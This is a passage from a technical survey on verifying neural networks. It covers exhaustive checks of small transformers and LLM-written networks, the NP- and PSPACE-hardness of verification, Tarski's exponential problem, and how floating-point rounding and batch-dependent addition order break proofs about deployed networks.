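A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also has a small input space if its vocabulary is tiny and its inputs are very short. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, and training used 384,000 random ones, less than 2.5% of the total.

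151 such networks were trained from different random starting points, and each was run on every input. Their average accuracy was 99.92%, an exact figure for these networks with no sampling error. Slides from the Topos Institute (2024) show the loop that checks every input in five lines of code and report an accuracy of 0.9973 for one network, which was wrong on about 45,000 inputs.

Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because this was the longest length they could check in full. The check takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations. Five numbers would take $2^{54}$, ten $2^{86}$, and twenty $2^{148}$, which is about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They estimated the accuracy on the longer sequences from samples. Proofs that used the structure of the weights could handle twenty numbers in under two minutes, but guaranteed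 an accuracy of only about 88%.

More recently, Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked networks that no one had trained. A language model had read a plain-language description of each task and written a short program that set all the weights. Enumeration then gave these results:

| Task | Inputs covered | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers | 327,680 | 4.5 s | Exact |
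| Day of the week for dates from 1600 to 2399 | 292,194 | 8 s | Exact after one correction |
| Value of Roman numerals up to 3,999 | 3,999 | 0.2 s | Exact |
| Choosing a route for a 32-bit network address | $2^{32}$, as $2^{20}$ patterns | 23 s | Exact |

The correction in the second row changed a single constant, which the language model had written as 4 instead of 5. The check found that the network got every date wrong by one day. Sampling would have caught this error on the first try, but not the rare failures of the altered networks described earlier.

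The researchers also had a language model write networks for 30 new tasks, and 25 of them were exactly correct on every input. The other five computed income tax. Their errors were at most 11 cents on every whole-dollar income up to two million dollars, for two filing statuses. All five passed because the researchers had decided beforehand to allow an error of one dollar, but they would all have failed a requirement to be exact to the cent.

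A completed check covers only the inputs that someone chose to list. The day-of-the-week network, for example, also outputs a weekday for dates that don't exist. The check also can't catch a mistake in the specification, so a network that implements last year's tax rates would pass a test against those rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program is simpler than a network for tasks like these. They think checked networks could be useful on hardware that runs only networks, or as exact parts of a larger trained model.

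About a million evaluations were enough to cover the four billion addresses in the last row of the table, because the network multiplies 12 of the 32 address bits by zero and none of the routes depends on those bits. A similar shortcut worked for a network that tests the checksum in 16-digit card numbers. Checking all $10^{16}$ possible inputs would take 116 days at a billion a second. Instead, the checker went through the digits one position at a time and kept only the distinct combinations of internal values and checksum remainder. There were 145 of them, and the whole check took a tenth of a second.

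Both shortcuts read the weights, so the lower bound for methods that only run the network doesn't apply to them. Training can also produce similarly simple components. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes trained blocks that answer yes-or-no questions about statements relating pairs of people. Each block amounts to a finite table, and two finite computations on that table show whether the block's answers are correct for inputs of every size. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute how little computation their own checks need to features that most trained networks lack: few active nodes, and weights that are small whole numbers or short binary fractions.

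## Why verification stays hard in the worst case

The card-checksum and address-routing networks were easy to check because the checker read their weights and found that huge groups of inputs behave alike. Probably no polynomial-time algorithm can avoid enumeration in every network by finding such a shortcut, because deciding whether any input violates the specification is NP-complete.

A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. For finite-precision networks, Alsmann and colleagues prove membership in NP by using a violating input as the short proof, since running the network once on that input confirms the violation.

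### A network built from a logic formula

The other half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, one of the first problems that complexity theorists proved NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of three literals, which are variables or negated variables. For example:

$$(x \lor y \lor z) \land (\lnot x \lor \lnot y \lor z) \land (x \lor \lnot y \lor \lnot z)$$

The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Alsmann and colleagues turn any such formula into a ReLU network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each part of the formula becomes a small piece of network:

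| Part of the formula | Piece of network | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variable x | ReLU(x) | x |
| Negation of x | ReLU(1 − x) | 1 if x = 0, otherwise 0 |
| Clause whose literals add up to s | ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) | 1 if s is at least 1, otherwise 0 |
| AND of n clauses whose values add up to t | ReLU(t − (n − 1)) | 1 if all n clauses are 1, otherwise 0 |

Here is the network for the example formula on two inputs:

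| | x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 | x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First clause | s = 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, value 1 | s = 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, value 1 |
| Second clause | s = 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, value 1 | s = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0, value 0 |
| Third clause | s = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, value 1 | s = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, value 1 |
| Output | ReLU(3 − 2) = 1 | ReLU(2 − 2) = 0 |

Some input violates the specification "the output is never 1" exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. In the example, five of the eight inputs violate it. Building the network takes about as long as reading the formula, so a fast verifier for all networks would also give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, and therefore for every problem in NP, since they all reduce to 3-SAT.

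This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. For example, every assignment to x, y and z makes one clause false in the formula that contains all eight possible clauses on them, but if x, y and z are all ½, each clause has s = 1.5 and the network outputs 1. If the format has only whole numbers, the input constraints 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 are enough to prevent this. If the format has fractions, the network needs an extra check on each input. For x between 0 and 1, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 at both ends and positive in between, so the output constraint can require it to be 0.

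Verification remains NP-hard even for networks that use only the fifteen numbers in the four-bit E2M1 format. The network described above needs enough bits to add up all the clause values, but it can instead combine the clauses two at a time, using ReLU(a + b − 1) as the AND of a and b. Every number in the computation is then −1, 0, 1, 2 or 3, all of which E2M1 represents exactly.

The opposite question, whether every input passes, is coNP-complete. If NP and coNP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no proof method gives every correct network a safety certificate that is both short and quick to check.

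The construction also gives the network exactly as many violating inputs as the formula has satisfying assignments. Computing a network's exact failure rate is therefore at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT formula. Random tests avoid this difficulty because they only estimate the rate.

Because networks can compute AND, OR and NOT, they can imitate any Boolean circuit, which is a loop-free arrangement of these gates. One such circuit multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers using several million gates. Suppose N is the product of two large primes, and the specification says that the corresponding network never outputs N unless one of the inputs is 1. The only counterexamples are the two prime factors of N, in either order. A verifier that was fast on every network would find them quickly and break RSA encryption, which relies on the difficulty of factoring such numbers.

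### Bit widths and specification languages

Verification remains decidable under richer specifications, but some versions of the problem seem to be harder than NP. Alsmann and colleagues compare two specification languages. A linear specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. A bit-vector specification can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs and combine conditions with AND, OR and NOT.

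They also distinguish two ways to pose the question. In one, the network is already quantised, and its file contains every weight in the format the computer will use. In the other, the file contains exact fractions, and a separate instruction gives the number of bits for the arithmetic.

| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
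| Width given separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, floating-point with constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Width given separately, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least that hard. NEXPTIME contains the problems whose yes-answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

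The separate instruction matters because it can specify very long numbers while adding little to the length of the question. The width is written in binary, so 21 digits are enough to specify arithmetic with $2^{20}$ bits, about a million. A single input number is then about a million bits long. Writing out a violating input therefore takes exponentially longer than writing the question, so the input no longer counts as a short proof. This can't happen with an already quantised network, because each weight in its file is as long as an input number.

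For linear specifications, Alsmann and colleagues argue that if a violating input exists, one with a short description also exists. Bit-vector specifications can constrain all million bits, so a short description isn't guaranteed. The algorithm for fixed-point arithmetic processes all the numbers in parallel from the lowest bit up, as in addition by hand, and stores the carries and its current position rather than any complete number. This takes little memory, but the search may take exponential time.

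Floating-point addition disrupts this procedure because it requires aligning the two numbers first. If their exponents differ by a million, the algorithm has to store a million bits until it reads the matching ones. A constant exponent width limits the shift. Without that limit, the best known method is to guess the entire input, so the last row of the table has only NEXPTIME as an upper bound. Nobody has determined where between PSPACE and NEXPTIME this case lies.

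The PSPACE-hardness result in the table comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020). The proof starts from formulas such as "for all x there is a y such that for all z ...". Proving such a formula true requires a lookup table for each "there is" variable, with a value for every setting of the "for all" variables that come before it. For k "for all" variables, a lookup table can have $2^k$ entries. The proof packs each lookup table into a single number with $2^k$ bits, and the specification tests all the positions at once with bitwise operations. For k = 20, these numbers have about a million bits, whereas deployed networks use 4 to 64 bits.

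Verifying quantised networks reaches PSPACE only when a bit-vector specification is combined with a separate width, according to a table by Alsmann and colleagues. With either one alone, the problem is NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than their idealised counterparts in real arithmetic, and readers have often taken the theorem to mean that quantisation itself raises the complexity. Alsmann and colleagues call this a misunderstanding and attribute the increase to the specification language, though their table suggests that the separate width is also needed. The conclusion that quantised networks are harder to verify also assumes that NP and PSPACE are different, which nobody has proved.

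The theorem was also meant to explain why, in practice, tools for quantised networks could handle only much smaller networks than tools for real arithmetic. It can't explain this for 8-bit networks, since both problems are NP-complete. Henzinger and colleagues also mention a more direct cause, which is that rounding turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase with many flat steps. The linear programming methods that work well on straight pieces perform poorly on the staircase.

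Some questions about quantised networks are PSPACE-complete at ordinary bit widths. A graph neural network takes a graph as input, such as the accounts in a social network and the links between them. Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove the result stated in their title, *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, even if the length of the question grows with the number of bits, as it does for an already quantised network. However, their specifications cover graphs of every size, so the search may have to consider graphs exponentially larger than the network itself. A feedforward network with a fixed number of inputs does not have this source of difficulty.

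### Many inputs or one very precise input

If the number of inputs and their bit width are fixed, enumeration takes the same number of runs however large the network is. Verifying networks with five 32-bit inputs is therefore a polynomial-time problem, even though it takes about $10^{48}$ runs. The hardness proof doesn't apply here because it uses a separate input for each variable in the formula. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the problem, so they don't determine whether a particular network can be verified in practice.

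In exact arithmetic, a single input is enough to make the problem hard, because one real number can hold any number of digits. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, store a whole assignment in one number between 0 and 1. Each variable becomes a base-4 digit, 1 for true and 3 for false. The assignment x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 from the example becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is

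$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{31}{64}.$$

The network reads the first digit with a function that equals 1 for inputs up to ½, rises linearly to 3 at ¾, and then stays at 3. Since 31/64 is below ½, the digit is 1. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the digit leaves 15/16, which is 0.33 in base 4, and the next layers read the next digit in the same way. The code uses only the digits 1 and 3 so that no valid code falls between ½ and ¾. The network needs this gap because a ReLU network computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from 1 to 3.

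A second number records whether each clause is true. At the start of each clause, the network divides this number by 4 and adds ¾. It subtracts the ¾ when it finds the clause's first true literal. After the last clause, the number is 0 if and only if every clause was true. The computation needs only three nodes per layer, though the number of layers grows with the number of variables times the number of clauses.

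Bournez and colleagues prove that verification is NP-complete for networks with one input and three nodes per layer if the input must be a valid code. If the input can be any real number from 0 to 1, their proof needs a fourth node per layer to measure the input's distance from a valid code. With one node per layer, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. The cases of two nodes per layer and of three nodes with arbitrary inputs remain open.

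A fixed number format removes this source of hardness. A 32-bit fraction holds 16 base-4 digits, enough to encode 16 variables, which have 65,536 possible assignments. The record of the clauses also needs two bits per clause, so rounding would soon erase the record of an early clause's failure.

### How far anyone can improve on exhaustive search

NP-completeness rules out polynomial-time verification if P ≠ NP, but an algorithm could still be much faster than trying all $2^n$ inputs. For more than two decades, researchers used two conjectures about satisfiability to judge how large that speedup could be. Under the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), 3-SAT with $n$ variables takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant $c > 0$. Under the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), for every $\varepsilon > 0$, k-SAT, the version with $k$ literals per clause, takes more than $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$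 steps if $k$ is large enough.

Both conjectures turned out to be false in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes an algorithm from OpenAI that counts the solutions of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in time

$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

multiplied by a polynomial in the length of the formula. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had independently found such an algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer checked in the language Lean.

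The new exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, but only slightly. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm does nothing but exhaustive search unless the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store.

The algorithm also helps little with networks, even in theory. Applying it requires turning the network into a formula, which needs variables for the gates as well as the inputs. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) converts a circuit with n inputs and g gates into a pair of 3-SAT formulas with up to n + 3g variables each. The resulting running time beats $2^n$ only for circuits with hardly more gates than inputs.

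Networks usually have far more gates than that. An ACAS Xu network has 160 input bits but about 13,000 weights, and its multiplications alone would take millions of gates. For a formula with ten million variables, the factor $\sqrt{\log n}/\log\log n$ is about 1.06, so the exponent would still be above nine million even if the hidden constant were 1, compared with 160 for enumerating the inputs.

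Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with the satisfiability hypothesis, a conjecture from 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves every satisfiability problem of length L in $2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps, for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict it. Brunner and colleagues also prove that the hypothesis carries over to other problems through translations like the one above. If the network file lists only the non-zero weights, its length is roughly proportional to the formula's. The hypothesis then implies that no algorithm verifies every network with a file of length L in, say, $2^{L^{0.99}}$ steps.

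Another surviving conjecture is closer to the claim that exhaustive search is optimal. It states that when clauses can have any length, no algorithm solves the formulas in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues point out that the new algorithms leave this conjecture open because they need a fixed clause length. The clause piece in the table above works for any number of literals, because its value is 1 whenever s is at least 1. A verifier that handled n one-bit inputs in $2^{0.99n}$ steps times a polynomial in the size of the network would therefore refute the conjecture.

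In 2010, Ryan Williams gave a different kind of reason to expect difficulty. He proved that even a slight improvement on exhaustive search for general circuits, by a factor such as $n^{\log n}$ that eventually exceeds every polynomial, would imply that some problem in NEXPTIME has no polynomial-size circuits. Complexity theorists had sought such a result for decades.

Wu and Wang use a version of his argument, which runs roughly as follows. Some problems provably take about $2^n$ steps, even for a machine that can guess and then check. One can express such a computation as a 3-SAT formula with about $2^n$ clauses. The formula is too long to write out, but a small circuit can produce any of its clauses. Suppose another small circuit could produce any bit of a satisfying assignment. A machine could then guess that circuit, connect it to the first, and check whether any clause fails, which is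 a question about one circuit with about $n$ inputs. If an algorithm could answer that question in far fewer than $2^n$ steps, the machine would finish sooner than is provably possible, so the small circuit for the assignment could not exist.

The theorem implies that finding a slightly faster verification method for all networks would also prove a major theorem about circuits, but it doesn't rule out such a method. The October algorithms have already led to smaller theorems about circuits. Wu and Wang prove that a certain problem needs circuits with more than a constant times $m\sqrt{\log m}/\log\log m$ gates, for infinitely many input lengths $m$. This bound is barely more than linear, and the problem comes from a class thought to be much larger than NP.

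Chukhin (2026) points out in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that nobody has proved even that much for problems in NP. Proving P ≠ NP through circuits would require a lower bound on circuit size that exceeds every polynomial. The closest recent advance concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that researchers had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. P ≠ NP itself remains unproved, so the hardness of verification still rests on an assumption.

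Some proofs about weaker kinds of computation need no such assumptions. Chukhin studies the problem of choosing one vector of zeros and ones from each of k lists so that no position contains a 1 in all the chosen vectors. With n vectors in each list, exhaustive search tries $n^k$ combinations. Chukhin proves that circuits with any fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates need at least $n^{k-\varepsilon}$ gates, for every ε > 0, once n and the length of the vectors are large enough. The corresponding conjecture for general algorithms, which are not limited to a fixed number of layers, is still open.

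### Versions of Rice's theorem for circuits

Some properties of what circuits compute are easy to decide, even when some circuits have them and others don't. For example, a single run decides whether a circuit outputs 1 when all its inputs are 0. This disproves a natural finite counterpart of Rice's theorem, that every such property is hard to decide.

Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan proved a narrower version in 2000, for properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1, such as whether at least one does or whether an even number do. If some circuits have such a property and others don't, then a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding it would yield one for every NP problem whose yes-answers never have more than one valid short proof. Factoring whole numbers can be put in this form, so each of these properties is at least as hard to decide as factoring, even those with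 no obvious link to satisfiability.

Boaz Barak and colleagues considered another version in a 2001 paper on obfuscation, the practice of scrambling a program so that people can run it but not understand it. They conjectured that if an efficient algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's function from the circuit's description, another efficient algorithm can decide it just by running the circuit. If this were true, reading a network's weights would never make an infeasible question about its function feasible.

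They showed that if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, the conjecture fails in a form where the algorithm only has to be right about certain kinds of circuits. The counterexample uses a circuit C that outputs a secret message when it receives a secret password, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only run C will almost never find the password. But a second circuit, D, takes the description of a circuit and tests whether that circuit gives the right message for the password. Anyone who has C's description can feed it to D and learn something that running C does not reveal. Reading the weights can therefore help greatly on some networks, as it did for the card checksum, even if no method helps on all of them.

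Floating-point arithmetic does not restrict networks to simple functions either. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that, on a wide range of inputs, networks can reproduce any table of floating-point inputs and outputs exactly, despite rounding in every operation. For sigmoid and tanh activations, the range includes all finite floating-point numbers. For ReLU, it includes all those smaller in magnitude than one eighth of the largest. The main condition is that the first layer can give different outputs for different inputs, because later layers can't separate two inputs that it has merged.

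Most of these tables would need enormous networks. For one 32-bit input and a yes-or-no output, there are $2^{2^{32}}$ possible tables, while W bits of weights can describe at most $2^W$ networks. Most tables therefore need around $2^{32}$ bits of weights, or half a gigabyte, as much as the table itself. The tables that much smaller networks can compute are a tiny and unusually regular minority, but they include the tables of networks built from 3-SAT formulas.

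## Exact arithmetic, floating-point arithmetic and the function that is deployed

The exhaustion theorem assumes that the set of inputs is finite, but verification can be decidable without that assumption. An algorithm can decide whether any input to a ReLU network in exact arithmetic violates a specification written as linear inequalities, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs.

### Infinitely many inputs, finitely many patterns

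A ReLU node is active if it passes its value through and inactive if it outputs 0. An activation pattern records which nodes are active, so a network with k ReLU nodes has at most $2^k$ patterns. Within one pattern, the network computes a linear formula plus a constant. The conditions for being in the pattern are also linear, because an active node needs a value of at least 0 and an inactive node a value of at most 0. Searching one pattern for a violation therefore means solving a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming does in polynomial time. The algorithm checks the patterns one by one and stops because there are finitely many.

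For example, the inputs a and b to the earlier network, ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a), can now be any real numbers from 0 to 3. The question is whether the output is ever below 2 when a − b is at least 2.

| Active nodes | Output | Inputs with a − b ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | None, since a = b |
| Only ReLU(a − b) | a − b | Output is at least 2 |
| Only ReLU(b − a) | b − a | None, since a ≤ b |
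| Neither | 0 | None, since a = b |

No pattern contains a violation, so the rule holds for all infinitely many inputs. The result is the same for real and rational inputs, because a system of linear inequalities with rational coefficients has a rational solution whenever it has a real one.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) extends this argument to any activation function made of finitely many straight pieces. It describes such a network by a formula of linear arithmetic whose length is proportional to the network's size. Algorithms can decide such formulas even when they mix "for all" and "there exists", so comparisons between infinitely many pairs of inputs are also decidable. Questions about small changes to the weights are harder because a weight multiplies a value that also depends on unknowns, which makes the constraints polynomial instead of linear.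 These questions are still decidable, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski described below.

Going through every pattern can take even longer than going through every input. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU nodes, which allow $2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns, compared with $10^{48}$ possible inputs. Most of these patterns match no input at all. Each of the 50 nodes in the first layer divides the five-dimensional input space along a flat boundary, and 50 such boundaries create at most

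$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{50}{i} = 2{,}369{,}936$$

regions. Every later layer can divide each region into at most that many pieces again, so six layers give at most about $2 \times 10^{38}$ patterns that actually occur. That is billions of times fewer than the inputs, though still far too many to try.

### Sigmoid, tanh and Tarski's question

Many networks use curved activation functions, such as

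$$\sigma(x) = \frac{e^x}{e^x + 1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tanh(x) = \frac{e^x - e^{-x}}{e^x + e^{-x}}.$$

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent from −1 to 1. Neither is piecewise linear, so there is no finite list of linear programs to solve.

In 1951, Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether any statement about the real numbers is true, as long as it uses only addition, multiplication, comparison and the usual logical words. He asked whether such an algorithm would still exist if statements could also use the exponential function $e^x$. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that the answer is yes if and only if verification in exact arithmetic is decidable for networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a function called NLReLU.

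One direction is easy to see. The equation y = σ(x) says the same as $y(e^x + 1) = e^x$, so anyone with an algorithm for Tarski's problem could translate a network into a statement about the real numbers and run the algorithm on it. For the other direction, networks have to express multiplication and exponentials, even though their layers only add numbers and multiply them by constants. A short calculation with NLReLU shows why this is possible. The function is

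$$\mathrm{NLReLU}(x) = \ln(\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 1),$$

so NLReLU(u − 1) equals ln u for every u of at least 1. Suppose u, v and w are all at least 1, and the specification requires

$$\mathrm{NLReLU}(w - 1) = \mathrm{NLReLU}(u - 1) + \mathrm{NLReLU}(v - 1).$$

This is a linear condition on three node values, but it forces w to be the product of u and v, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Similarly, NLReLU(w − 1) = u forces w to be $e^u$. With some extra cases for smaller and negative numbers, we can therefore express whether a given equation built from addition, multiplication and exponentials has a solution as a verification question. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that an algorithm for such equations would imply a positive answer to Tarski's question.

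The theorem covers networks that can mix all four activation functions. It doesn't show that networks with only sigmoids are equally hard.

Tarski's question is still open, according to Bollig's lecture notes from April 2026. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that the answer is yes if Schanuel's conjecture holds for the real numbers. The conjecture concerns n numbers that are linearly independent over the rationals, meaning that none of them is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that among these numbers and their exponentials, at least n are algebraically independent, meaning that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. Applied to 1 and e, for example, it implies that no such equation connects e and $e^e$. *Transcending Algebraic Geometry* (October 2026) describes the conjecture as an open problem, and D'Aquino and Eterović still had to assume it in *Revisiting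 the conjectures of Shapiro and Schanuel* (November 2026).

Suppose a specification requires an output above 0, and the lowest output that a sigmoid network can produce agrees with 0 to a thousand decimal places. If the true minimum is slightly above or below 0, computing more digits will eventually show this, but no number of digits can prove that it is exactly 0. Schanuel's conjecture matters here because it would, roughly speaking, rule out exact equalities that don't follow from the ordinary laws of algebra and exponents.

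*On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) proves that, if the conjecture holds for the real numbers, a certain computable list of axioms for the real numbers with exponentiation is enough to prove or disprove every statement in Tarski's language. The axioms require, among other things, that $e^x$ is its own derivative. An algorithm can then go through all possible proofs in order of length until it finds a proof of the statement or of its negation. Anyone could run this search today, and any answer it gave would be correct even if the conjecture is false, because the axioms are true of the real numbers. The conjecture is needed only to guarantee that the search always ends.

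A proof that the problem is undecidable would be surprising because it would refute Schanuel's conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that decidability is equivalent to a weak form of that conjecture. The problem does become undecidable if statements can also use the sine function and the constants π and ln 2. The integers are exactly the solutions of sin(πx) = 0, so these statements can express the undecidable questions of integer arithmetic.

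The difficulty also disappears if we ask whether the highest output is at least 0 but accept either answer when that output is between −ε and 0, for some small ε > 0. We can compute a limit on how fast a sigmoid network's output changes, so evaluating the network accurately enough on a fine enough grid answers the question. According to Isac and colleagues, this version is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) likewise proves NP-completeness for a robust version of verification that covers the sigmoid, tanh and GELU activation functions.

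Verification of the deployed function is decidable without a tolerance or a conjecture, whatever the answer to Tarski's question. In a 16-bit format, the sigmoid is a table with 65,536 entries, and in a 32-bit format the table has about four billion. A network built from such tables is itself a finite table, and each output is a stored number that can be compared exactly with 0.

### Rounding and the order of addition

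The table for a rounded function can lack properties that the original function has. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a cheap substitute for the sigmoid that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, this happens:

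| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286102294921875 | 0.937499940395355224609375 |

This happens because adding 1 takes the second input past 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far apart as just below it. The sum rounds up, so the denominator is slightly too large and the quotient falls. A proof that SoftSign never decreases is therefore correct for the real-valued model but does not apply to the program.

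The order of additions can matter even more. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses the sum $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ in 64-bit "double precision" arithmetic, rounding downward. Just above $2^{53}$, only every second whole number can be represented, so $2^{53} + 1$ rounds down to $2^{53}$ and the result is 0. Calculating $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ instead gives 1, because the large numbers cancel first. With more precision the problem starts at larger numbers, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

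Each node in a network adds up many products, so a network file that lists the weights but not the order of additions doesn't fully determine the deployed function. Usually the differences are tiny, and they change a label only if two scores are almost equal. There is a standard bound on their size. With rounding to the nearest number and no overflow or underflow, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about

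$$(n - 1) \cdot u \cdot (|x_1| + |x_2| + \dots + |x_n|),$$

where u is $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers and $2^{-53}$ for 64-bit numbers. For 50 numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, this is about three millionths of the sum of their sizes.

A proof about the real-valued model can therefore carry over to the deployed function if the margin it proves between two scores is larger than their combined rounding error. If a verifier shows that the correct class's score always exceeds the others by at least 0.01, and the accumulated rounding error can't exceed 0.001 per score, the correct class also has the highest score in deployment, whatever the order of addition. But the error bound depends on the size of the numbers before they cancel. For $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, the bound is about 4, although the exact answer is 1. A network with large weights that nearly cancel can thus have an error bound too large for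 the proof to carry over.

Fixed-point numbers on the same grid add exactly as long as the total stays in range, so their order doesn't matter. Wrap-around addition, which made the two-bit network fail earlier, also gives the same result in every order, but clipping can make the result depend on the order. In an 8-bit format from −128 to 127 that replaces larger results with 127, the sum 100 + 100 − 100 is 27 from left to right, but 100 if the subtraction comes first. A quantised network can avoid this by adding in a wider format, such as 32 bits.

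### Verifiers and deployed networks

Verification researchers have known for years that rounding can invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that floating-point error can break verifiers' guarantees. According to Szász and colleagues, Jia and Rinard's method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Szász and colleagues made a more general argument about verifiers, which are usually called sound if they never approve a network that violates the specification. Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but only to enclose the output of the real-valued model. The deployed network's output can lie outside that enclosure, and running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because that only tightens the enclosure around the real-valued output.

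The sum from the previous example shows how this happens in interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with lower and upper bounds and rounds them outward. For $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order gets 0. Szász and colleagues prove that such cases exist in any environment that allows every order of addition, whichever fixed rounding rule it uses. They prove the same for a more elaborate method that tracks how errors in different values depend on each other.

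Szász and colleagues then tested ten verifier configurations, based on several kinds of bounds, on networks whose deployed behaviour could differ from the real-valued model. None of the ten covered every behaviour the deployed networks could show. Some covered several cases, but the researchers attribute part of that success to luck, since the theory doesn't guarantee it. The networks were built for this test, so the result doesn't measure how often an ordinary trained network violates a property that a verifier has proved. It does show that a proof about the real-valued model can't protect against someone who supplies a network in bad faith.

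A verifier can do better if the deployed program always adds in the same known order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic encloses the deployed result if it follows that order and uses the same number format and rounding rule. An exhaustive check can simply run the deployed program itself. Both approaches depend on the program giving the same output every time it runs on a given input.

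### One input, several outputs

Many deployed networks don't always give the same output for the same input. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, adds the parts in parallel and combines them. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Szász and colleagues compared two libraries on ordinary processors and GPUs, with batches of one and ten. Some of their test networks classified the same images differently when only the batch size changed.

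Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in a language model in September 2025. They gave the model Qwen3-235B the same prompt 1,000 times and always chose the token with the highest score, which should have produced the same reply each time. They got 80 different replies. All 1,000 runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued one way and eight another. Once two replies differ in one token, the network receives different inputs from then on, so a rounding difference can lead to a different text.

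He and colleagues traced the variation to batch size. Each calculation was repeatable for a given batch, but the server grouped requests into batches whose size depended on how many arrived at the same time. They rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 replies were then identical, though the program ran more slowly. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues reported in the same year that the accuracy of a reasoning model with seven billion parameters varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of GPUs.

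The exhaustion theorem assumed that a program always gives the same output for the same input. Szász and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the deployed function return the set of all outputs that have some chance of occurring. The specification must then accept every output in the set. For example, adding $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$ can start with any of the three pairs, and the set of results is {0, 1}.

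The question remains decidable because a finite sum has finitely many orders of addition. The checking loop can treat the order as one more input, just as it treated the random seed earlier. If the order depends only on the batch size and the machine, the loop needs to try only the combinations that the operator allows. However, if any order is possible, the number of cases grows very quickly. The number of ways to add n numbers in pairs is

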